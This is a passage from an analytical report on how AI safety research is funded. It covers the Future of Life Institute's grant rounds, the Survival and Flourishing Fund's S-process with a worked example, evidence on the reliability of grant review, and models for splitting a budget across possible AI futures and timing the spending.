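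The grant also left behind an organisation, the Governance of AI Program, which grew out of the centre. Bostrom ran it with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and it went on to study China's AI strategy and relations between firms and governments. Progress towards policy was slow. About three years in, Jade Leung, one of its researchers, told the institute that the team didn't yet have robust, concrete recommendations for the near term. It's hard to know how much of this to credit to the grant, since the Future of Humanity Institute had existed since 2005 and Bostrom, its director, had just written a bestseller.

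### The 2017 review

Most of the public evidence on results is in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which relies heavily on the impressions of two people, Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel. Neither was an outsider. Dewey had helped run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Lempel had been its main contact with the institute. They had not evaluated the projects in depth, and they avoided naming most of them. Their verdicts were:

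- Four projects seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition.
- Six were policy and strategy projects that it probably wouldn't have funded. Some of these might have gone ahead anyway.
- Eight went to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good, who were somewhat likely to have done similar work regardless.
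- Two went to a charity that teaches reasoning skills and to its summer programme. Open Philanthropy had since funded both directly.

Even if none of these groups overlap, they cover only 29 of the 37 grants, so at least eight got no verdict.

Thirteen good bets out of 37 could be an excellent or a disappointing return on speculative research, depending on what else $7 million would have bought. The verdict on policy and strategy is the most relevant to AI futures and the least favourable, but it is based on what the staff called a brief review. The staff named no projects, so it's unclear whether they counted Bostrom's centre among the six.

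The most useful evidence comes from the projects, about eight of the 37, that were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 works out to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the average for all the research projects. If these eight were doing as well as the others, the institute hadn't run out of good things to fund, and a still broader round might have been worthwhile. But Open Philanthropy gave no matching figure for the projects above the bar. It also thought some of the eight might have been funded without its help, which would have meant smaller grants for others.

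After a year and a half, the institute reported 87 workshops and 43 peer-reviewed papers, a little over one paper per team. It's difficult to conclude much from either number, because a workshop counted even if a grantee only took part, and many grants had more than a year left to run.

There is better evidence that the competition brought in new people. AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, and credited the institute's grants with setting off growth in small-scale technical work that year. Companies were also spending more, so the grants can't account for all the growth. Open Philanthropy believed the competition had made safety research more respectable among academics in neighbouring fields, though it couldn't say by how much. It thought its own share of that effect was probably small because the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

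Small grants might also have helped funders find people who deserved larger ones. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received the round's biggest project grant, $342,727. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million towards a new centre under him, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). But Russell was already one of the best-known people in AI, so funders didn't need the competition to find him.

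Breadth also took a lot of staff time. Lempel thought the benefits of taking part were worth the money, but was less sure they were worth his time. He had helped design the final budgets for a number of the grants, and thought that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without his help.

To compare breadth with depth properly, we would need to know what the same money would have done as, say, ten grants of $700,000. It would also help to know how many of the best rejected applicants did the work anyway. Open Philanthropy reported on neither. On this evidence, the round probably enlarged the field quickly, but we can't tell whether it found better ideas than a few large grants would have.

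### Relabelled research

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers apply the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway. The institute had foreseen the problem. Its F.A.Q. includes a question from an imaginary applicant who wants to "repackage" a fairly mainstream research programme. The institute answered that this was "fishing for money" and that it would not fund such proposals or renew any it had funded by mistake.

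The call welcomed work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term ones, but that rule is hard to enforce. A researcher who has spent ten years finding bugs in banking software can truthfully write that advanced AI will need software without bugs, and then carry on as before. Reviewers can check that her topic fits, but they can't easily find out what she would have done without the grant. If she would have done the same work anyway, the funder has got very little for its money.

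Small grants may make this worse. An extra $60,000 a year won't persuade many professors to change their lab's direction, but it helps a project that is already under way. A large grant can pay for people who do nothing else, though it also gives people more reason to pretend. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many of the 37 projects it suspected.

### A narrower round in 2018

Open Philanthropy also gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000, mainly to help it run a call for technical research on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's second competition opened in December 2017. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) required applicants to work on artificial general intelligence or explain why their project was a necessary step towards making it safe. The institute expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and related technical fields, and it published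 a list of topics that safety researchers had suggested.

This wasn't quite the plan from 2015, when the institute had meant to concentrate on the areas that proved most successful. It now explained that other funders had entered the field and many of them were paying for work on current or near-term systems, which left research on general intelligence short of money. The institute could have made this argument without learning anything from the first 37 grants. It kept the 15% cap on overheads and the rule against fishing for money.

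The competition was also much smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten shared $2 million. The average grant was $200,000, about a third more than the average project grant in 2015. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners. Their projects suggest that the institute had narrowed the kind of AI it would fund research on without settling on one future. The Anh Han at Teesside University got about $225,000 to study whether rivals in an AI race would keep to safety agreements, a question that only arises if there are several competitors. José Hernández-Orallo at Cambridge got $220,000 to study different paradigms of general intelligence and the risks of each. Dafoe got $276,000 for the governance programme that had grown out of Bostrom's centre.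 Two other winners, Owain Evans and Stefano Ermon, had also won grants in 2015.

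## How do funders pick one proposal over another?

In 2015 a panel of reviewers ranked finished proposals for the Future of Life Institute. The larger funders now mostly use other methods. At Coefficient Giving, a staff member usually takes on a project and argues for it internally, and Longview Philanthropy also relies on its staff's judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a small group of outsiders to assign numerical values to the projects they evaluate, and an algorithm turns those values into grants. Smaller sums are given out by individuals with their own budgets and, occasionally, as prizes.

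### Staff investigation

Coefficient Giving chooses which problems to work on by asking how important, neglected and tractable they are. A problem is important if it affects many people badly, neglected if others spend little on it, and tractable if more money would help. Staff ask similar questions about individual projects.

Funders also accept long shots. Suppose a grantmaker makes ten grants of $1 million each. Nine achieve nothing, and the tenth does as much good as $30 million spent in the ordinary way. The ten grants were a good bet overall, even though most of them failed. Coefficient Giving calls this approach hits-based giving.

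A single investigator takes on a proposal, talks to the applicant and to people who know the work, often reshapes the plan, and makes the case for it to a senior colleague. An odd proposal therefore needs only one or two supporters. The funder's interest in neglected work also helps proposals to study a future that nobody else is paying to study. Robin Hanson's 2016 grant is one example. But if nobody on the staff finds a proposal interesting, it may never get an investigator.

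### Calls that list topics

A call for proposals opens funding to people the funder doesn't know, but mostly for work on the topics it lists. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. Nearly all of them concerned the behaviour and inner workings of AI models, which left little room for studies of AI futures.

Open Philanthropy's call on AI governance gave applicants more room. Its *Request for proposals* lists six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and "strategic analysis and threat modeling". Work on AI futures belongs mainly under the last, which covers how AI might cause a catastrophe, when it might become powerful enough to do so, and how fast it would advance. Applicants didn't have to assume any particular future, and Open Philanthropy expected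 many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

Applicants first filled in a form meant to take no more than an hour, and staff aimed to reply within three weeks. At this stage, staff looked mainly at whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, what the applicant had done before, and how well the applicant thought about strategy. They left the project's budget, its size and its own risks for the full application.

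For a first grant, Open Philanthropy usually preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It wanted smaller projects to try other funders first. AI Impacts' $49,310 grant from 2015 would have been far below this range. Open Philanthropy also preferred researchers with a good record, working with an established institution on a question whose answer could change what a government or company does. A think tank that wants to compare ways of enforcing an AI treaty would easily fit these preferences. A lone writer with a detailed account of one unlikely future would meet few of them, although no rule would exclude her.

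### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on four to twelve "recommenders", who read the applications and meet several times. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) set out the rest of the procedure when it announced that year's second round of grants:

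1. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. At each turn it assigns some money to whichever project that recommender values most at that point.
3. The recommenders look at the result, vote on what to discuss, and revise their numbers until the end of the last meeting.
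4. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, makes similar estimates about the recommenders themselves, which affect how much money each one directs. He can then adjust the final amounts.

In 2021 each turn was worth $1,000, but this example uses $100,000 turns to keep it short. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have three turns each. Three projects have applied. One forecasts AI progress, one studies treaties between rival powers, and one describes in great detail a future in which brain emulation comes first. Ana thinks the emulation study is worthless, but Ben loves it.

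The table gives the value that each of them puts on a project's first, second and third $100,000, whoever pays it.

| | Forecasting | Treaties | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 10, 7, 5 | 8, 6, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Ben** | 6, 5, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 7, 6, 2 |

The table below lists the turns in order. The three middle columns show how much the person whose turn it is values the next $100,000 for each project.

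| Turn | Forecasting | Treaties | Emulation | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 | Forecasting |
| 2. Ben | 5 | 5 | 7 | Emulation |
| 3. Ana | 7 | 8 | 0 | Treaties |
| 4. Ben | 5 | 4 | 6 | Emulation |
| 5. Ana | 7 | 6 | 0 | Forecasting |
| 6. Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 | Treaties |

Each project ends up with $200,000. Ben never pays for forecasting, although he rates it quite highly, because Ana funds it before he does. By his last turn, the emulation study already has most of the money he thinks it can use, so he switches to treaties.

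A committee that averaged the two sets of numbers would give the emulation study nothing. Its first $100,000 has an average value of 3.5, while all six blocks for the other two projects average at least 4, so those projects would take the whole $600,000. Ana's values and Ben's both add up to 41, so neither has skewed the averages by using bigger numbers. Bigger numbers wouldn't help in the S-process anyway, because if Ben doubled all of his, his order of preference would stay the same and every turn would go the same way.

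Ben's share of the money matters more. If Tallinn moved $100,000 from Ben to Ana, she would spend it on treaties too, so nothing would change. But if he moved all of Ben's money to her, the emulation study would get nothing.

The fund wants its system to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone likes, and says it generally does.

### What the S-process does in practice

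The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a $34.3 million round with twelve recommenders. Six were on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1,607,000. The Freedom Track recommenders directed $1,561,000 of that, and the Main Track recommenders directed $46,000. More than a third of the recipients got money from the recommenders of just one track.

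Those splits somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. As with Ben and forecasting, a recommender may like a project and still give it nothing because someone else has already funded it. But that year the fund also added a simulated recommender that used the mean of everyone's values, and this averaging produced different results. The simulated recommender directed about a tenth of the money. It allocated $676,000 to the safety research group FAR AI, compared with $243,000 from all twelve people together.

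Tallinn's estimates of the recommenders also had a large effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track's three recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $14 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. The largest recommendation, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, so the method can support work on one particular path.

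In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), Survival and Flourishing Fund staff also used the recommenders' numbers to simulate where another $5 million or $15 million would go. The AI Futures Project would get only $20,000 of the extra $5 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get $220,000 of it, or $1.2 million if the extra sum were $15 million. The recommenders had already given the AI Futures Project more than they gave anyone else, and they saw better uses for additional money.

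In its early form the method also rewarded large requests. In 2021 recommenders set a value for a project's first dollar, *v*, and an amount, *M*, beyond which extra money would be useless. By default the value of each further dollar fell in a straight line from *v* to zero at *M*, so after a project had received *x* dollars the next one was worth *v*(1 − *x*/*M*). Suppose the money runs out when the next dollar is worth half of *v*. A project with an *M* of $200,000 gets $100,000, and an equally good project with an *M* of $1 million gets $500,000. Recommenders could change the shape of the line, but one of them thought they hadn't fully corrected for this. In 2015, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute urged its applicants to ask for as little as possible.

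The same recommender thought that in 2021 there was too much money for the number of good applications. To get funded, a project mostly needed one person to consider it better than nothing. Enthusiasm wasn't essential, but it got the project a larger grant.

A funder can also set topics for an S-process round. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a $4.1 million round in 2024 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) limited to hardware-based safeguards. In the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Freedom Track covers ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covers work on monopolies in advanced AI. Neither track specifically calls for studies of AI futures, but a researcher who studies unipolar futures could tell from these topics where to apply.

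### Regranting

Manifund funds projects through regrantors, who can each spend a budget without asking anyone, so money can arrive within days. This suits small, early or strange projects, such as three months of work on a scenario that no institution has heard of. Few regrantors could pay a team for five years, so regranting is a poor fit for long studies. Knowing a regrantor also helps an applicant get funded.

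The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a similar method to screen applicants. It gives budgets to a group of people who can make payments, called speculation grants, before a round ends. An applicant who gets one is guaranteed a place in the round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so a project usually needs funding from someone in this group before it reaches the recommenders.

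Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, launched a version for other donors in 2026. According to *Lightcone Commons*, donors can back projects directly or follow evaluators they trust, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Donors can also appoint regrantors. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round funds that project, the $10,000 goes back into her budget, so she can take a risk on another early project.

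Evaluators on the platform earn 2% of whatever donors give on their advice. This pays them for the work but also gives them a reason to recommend spending more.

### Prizes

Open Philanthropy launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 to find arguments that could change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six prizes totaling $225,000. One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets weren't pricing in powerful AI within 30 years. Several other winners argued that the risk was lower than people feared.

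A prize is a good way to attract critics. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument without accepting its conclusion. Entrants didn't need a track record, an institution or a budget. But they had to do the work before they knew whether they would be paid, so a prize suits an essay better than a three-year study.

Schukraft wrote that the judges could easily imagine a different panel reasonably picking different winners, and he asked researchers not to treat the winning topics as the best ones to explore. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views. It had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research, so even in this case most of the money came through grants.

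### From open calls to active grantmaking

By spring 2026 Coefficient Giving had more money for AI than its staff could give away, and it was advising dozens of other donors. In May Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, publicly urged people to apply for jobs there. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If a job went unfilled, he said, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

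Muehlhauser's team responds to proposals and renews past grants, but it was putting more effort into active grantmaking, in which staff look for an important gap, find someone to start a project that would fill it, and help the founder get going. Muehlhauser said the team made this change because it expected powerful AI sooner than it previously had, and because it hadn't received good applications for many of the remaining gaps.

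Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications. The team closed an open call, probably the one on governance, to free up that time. Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough staff to do both. Coefficient Giving still had other calls open that summer.

He wanted people to build or run projects such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for checking that parties keep to an AI agreement, and more specialised auditors. A researcher with an unusual question about AI futures would find it harder to get funded this way, because someone at Coefficient Giving would have to think of the question first. Staff might also answer it themselves, as Claire Zabel's team does.

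The Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, is relying on open applications instead. Its managers expect many of their best grants to go to projects they wouldn't have known to ask for. They plan to make mostly grants of less than $150,000, often to people who are just starting out. The argument for open applications is good, particularly for research, where the most useful question may be one no funder has considered. But the fund started with about $1 million, a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work in 2026.

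### Why do well-known groups still need money?

Muehlhauser's appeal puzzled Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). He asked why good organisations that everyone knew about were still short of money if Coefficient Giving had some to spare. He named five that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The first three study or test AI models, MATS trains safety researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI.

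Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in people for a month or two, some without long experience in AI safety, and that they direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if the job is too hard for such people, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser didn't discuss the five groups individually. He gave several reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admires might still have a gap:

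- It may want money from other funders, so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving.
- It could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant.

He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant that was coming. He thought many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices were fine, but he sometimes had private information that made him more doubtful. He wondered whether its recommenders would have decided differently with more time. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take much longer than answering applications.

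This answers part of the question, because an organisation that wants independence, or whose next project isn't good enough, would have a funding gap however many people Coefficient Giving hired. But the other two reasons support Alexander. If money is plentiful and staff time is scarce, quick top-ups for groups that staff already trust look like an efficient use of both, which is all he was asking for. How much the top-ups would achieve depends on how many gaps are of each kind, and Muehlhauser gave no figures.

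The Survival and Flourishing Fund couldn't have filled the funding gaps on its own. In its 2025 round, it recommended about $2.8 million in total for four of Alexander's five groups, leaving out Apollo.

### How reliable is grant review?

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety grantmakers agree, so the best evidence comes from medicine and general science. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers rate and criticise applications from the same set of 25, and found no agreement about which were better. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

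In four mock panels, discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement but did not bring different panels into agreement with each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

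Reviewers may still be able to recognise a bad proposal. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that all the applications in the experiment had won NIH money, some at once and others after revision. Telling good from excellent is harder than telling good from poor. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top ones.

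Reviewers can still disagree when proposals vary more in quality. When 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had been denied funding, they agreed very little. There are exceptions, such as the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training networks, where *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It estimates the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, at between 0.18 and 0.29.

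Averaging several reviews gives a more reliable score. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A reliability of 0.75 is commonly considered good. Reaching it takes eight reviewers if *r* is 0.29 and fourteen if *r* is 0.18. The Norwegian funders typically used three to five.

Hesselberg and colleagues attributed only about 3% of the variation in disagreement between reviewers to stable habits, such as scoring harshly or generously. Most of the variation was linked to the particular application or had no cause they could identify. More in-depth reviews differed slightly less, by about 6% of the average disagreement, while those by hand-picked specialists differed about 15% more.

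It's unclear how far this carries over to AI safety. Unlike an NIH reviewer, a Coefficient Giving investigator can question an applicant and change the plan, which may catch mistakes. But medical researchers share methods and eventually see results, while people who study AI futures often disagree about what would count as a good result. It would be surprising if they agreed more about proposals than medical researchers do. When a single investigator handles a grant, there is also no second score to compare with hers.

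In the S-process, several recommenders judge the same project, but it's hard to tell from their opinions how reliable they are. Tallinn looks for people with different perspectives, so when one gives a project a million dollars and another gives it nothing, they may want different things. The S-process also depends less on agreement than a panel does, because it was designed to let one person's enthusiasm get a project funded.

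If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder loses little by spreading money across more of the proposals near the funding cutoff. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and her colleagues suggested removing the weaker proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery. For a very large grant, the evidence points towards asking several people to judge it separately before discussing it.

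### Borrowing from older foundations

In 2025 a critic looked up the careers of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Six had worked at charities outside effective altruism, one as a senior fundraiser for a decade. None of the staff appeared to have made grants at an older foundation. The search relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, so it could have missed someone. The critic, who had run an AI policy group, thought funders gave too much to research and too little to advocacy.

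The argument was that grantmakers normally learn from results. A funder that fights malaria can count cases to find out which grants worked. In AI governance the results are distant and hard to interpret, so staff can't easily teach themselves to choose well and should borrow methods from people who have done it longer. Muehlhauser would probably dispute some of this, because he believes his organisation has learned a good deal from the results of the hundreds of AI grants it has made since 2015.

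The critic mainly wanted written scoring guides. In American homelessness programmes, a project might get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Grantmakers could still overrule the total, but they would have to explain why. Staff who use a scoring guide have to decide what matters most to them before they meet applicants, whose charm might otherwise sway them.

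Open Philanthropy had published criteria for its governance call, but it gave them no weights and assessed applications "holistically". Weights would be easy to add, but it's less obvious what to award points for when the product is a report on a future that may never happen. The critic doubted that papers or citations are much evidence of whether research reduces the danger, and there is no concrete result to count, as there is with apartments.

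A scoring guide probably wouldn't make reviewers agree, either. From 2019, three of the four Norwegian funders used the same criteria, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small improvements from clearer criteria and more structured forms. Scoring could also hurt unusual proposals, which tend to do badly on criteria written for ordinary ones.

The stronger argument for a guide is that applicants would know what a funder expected. The critic's group had received money from these funders and hired staff without knowing how many meetings with officials, changes to bills or press mentions the funders expected for $2 million. With clear targets, the group might have worked differently or turned the money down.

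## How should a budget be split between futures that may not happen?

A funder with good proposals for studying several futures knows that most of the research will describe something that never happens. A fairly simple calculation usually gives a better answer than putting all the money on the most likely future. The funder has to estimate how likely each future is and how much research would help if it happened, then allow for additional money doing less good as spending grows. The examples below use three futures and invented numbers.

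### Three futures and $10 million

Suppose only one of three futures can happen: ordinary AI leaves one group in control, ordinary AI leaves several rivals in control, or brain emulation arrives first. To find each future's weight, the funder multiplies its probability by its helpfulness, meaning the good that a given amount of research would do if that future came about.

| Future | Probability | Helpfulness | Weight | Share of $10M |
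|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group in control | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | $3.6M |
| Several rivals | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | $4.3M |
| Brain emulation first | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | $2.1M |

The last column assumes logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of the money spent on a future adds the same amount of good. If *w* is a future's weight and *x* is the money spent on it, the expected good is *w* ln(*x*) and the next dollar is worth *w*/*x*. The split is best when *w*/*x* is the same for all three futures, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving money to a future where the next dollar is worth more. Each future should therefore get a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight. The weights add up to 1.4, so the second future gets 0.6/1.4 of $10 million, or about $4.3 million.

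Emulation gets a fifth of the money, although it has only a tenth of the probability.

The reason to split the money is diminishing returns, not caution. If every dollar did as much good as the first, the funder should spend all $10 million on the second future and accept a 60% chance of wasting it. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* makes a similar point about dividing money between broad causes. A philanthropist can take bigger risks than an investor because it can't go bankrupt in the same way, but a large funder that backed only one cause would run out of that cause's best opportunities. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to concentrate on one area.

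*Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* uses a different rule, which sets each option's share to the probability that it is the best one. In this example, the split would be $5 million, $4 million and $1 million. The funder wouldn't have to guess how helpful research would be, but the split would not reflect that research on emulation might do three times as much good.

### Does every doubling do the same good?

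The main argument for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It concerns problems that get solved when total spending reaches a certain amount, but nobody knows the amount even roughly. If it could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to contain it, then each of the about ten doublings has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million is therefore as useful as going from $500 million to $1 billion. In general, if the amount lies between *a* and *b*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is ln(*z*/*a*)/ln(*b*/*a*).

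Whole fields may also have logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern. Some funders may be assuming logarithmic returns without noticing. Coefficient Giving asks how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that if importance and tractability stay constant as spending rises, total progress must be logarithmic.

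The pattern probably fails when a field is very new. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that found that progress in young fields grows with the square root of the number of contributors. Research on AI futures is still young. With square-root returns, each future's share is proportional to the square of its weight, so the $10 million splits into $3.6 million, $5.1 million and, for emulation, $1.3 million, which is much less than it gets under the earlier pattern.

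### When others have already paid

Now suppose other funders have already spent $8 million on the first future, $1 million on the second and nothing on emulation. The value of the next dollar depends on total spending, so it is about 0.06 (0.5/8) in the first future and 0.6 (0.6/1) in the second.

The funder should now give nothing to the first future, $6.3 million to the second and $3.7 million to emulation. Another dollar would then be worth about 0.08 in either of the two funded futures, still more than it would be worth in the first.

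The proportions depend on the budget. A donor with up to $500,000 should give it all to emulation. Above that, two-thirds of each extra dollar should go to the second future and one-third to emulation, with nothing for the first future until the budget passes $13.4 million. The most likely future can therefore be the worst choice for a small donor. A future that few people expect can be the best choice if nobody else is paying to study it, as Open Philanthropy believed when it funded Robin Hanson.

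The formula makes this case look too strong, because the logarithm gives the very first dollar spent on a future infinite value.

### When a study has a minimum size

In practice, the first dollar may do nothing, because half a team might produce an unfinished model that no one can use. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for such problems, where part of the work has a large and predictable cost, and he doesn't expect logarithmic returns near that cost.

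Suppose each study needs at least $3 million, the funder has only $5 million, and no one else has spent anything. A proportional split would give the three futures $1.8 million, $2.1 million and $1.1 million, leaving the funder with three unfinished studies. It should instead pay for one study, of the second future, because that future has the largest weight.

Other people's money can change that. If someone has already given $1 million to a team studying the second future, the funder can complete that study with $2 million and spend its remaining $3 million on the first future, which has the next largest weight.

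The choice is harder with $10 million, because emulation's proportional share is $2.1 million and the funder would have to take almost $900,000 from the other two studies to reach the $3 million minimum. That is worth doing if the first $3 million spent on a study achieves at least about twice as much as the next $3 million would. Otherwise the funder should drop emulation and make the other two studies bigger.

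### Early AI against late AI

Cotton-Barratt used the same reasoning to compare work on AI that comes soon with work on AI that comes later. In his model, *soon* (S) meant within 20 years and *later* (L) meant 20 to 70 years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives this formula for the value of a little extra soon-focused work, relative to the same amount of later-focused work:

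*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

*p* is the probability of each case. *n* measures how relevant today's work will be when AI arrives. It usually favours the near future, because it's easier to predict what will be useful then. *r* is all the relevant work that will have been done by the time AI arrives, including work not yet started. The formula divides by *r* because extra work is worth less when there is more of it.

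Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers:

| Ratio | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

The first three middle estimates multiply to about 3.3. So an extra dollar aimed at early AI did about three times as much good, even though they thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

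That model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model in which work attracts more work, and a 1% boost today leaves the total 1% larger from then on. The ratio becomes *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S), where *h* is the work already done. The middle estimates give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

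The results depend heavily on uncertain inputs. In the first model, using the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project of either kind is often better than a typical project of the other.

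The Future of Life Institute put $119,670 into this line of research in its 2015 round. According to *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), the project was supposed to estimate the inputs properly, partly by checking how well people had prepared for earlier challenges they foresaw. After presenting his ideas at a workshop in June 2016, Cotton-Barratt decided that the model should also separate futures in which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage from those in which nobody does. That would have brought unipolar and multipolar futures into the same calculation as early and late ones. By early 2017 he was still mostly offering a way to frame the choice. His talk slides, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (Cotton-Barratt, 2017), reduce the formula to an odds ratio multiplied by a leverage ratio and give no new estimates.

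The 2015 estimates are also out of date. A funder might now think early and late AI are equally likely, which would raise the first ratio from 0.22 to 1. If early AI has also attracted more attention, so that late AI will get only 2.2 times as much work as early AI instead of 10 times, the answer is still 3.3.

### How fast should the money go out?

A funder also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

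They assumed that returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to that year's progress, and doubling the influence budget adds 15%. Research slowly goes out of date. Influence fades much faster and costs more each year as other people compete for it. Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, *S*, and the chance that things go well if AGI arrives at that moment is

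1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where *l* sets its steepness and *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance. The funder wants to maximise the average of this chance over all the dates when AGI might arrive, discounting later dates by 2% a year.

The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. (Cook and Corlouer's own figures for the hard cases vary by a few points.)

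| Even chance of AGI by | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Funders were then spending at most about 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend more in nearly every case. Allowing for uncertainty about most of the inputs lowered the best constant rate to 4–6% a year.

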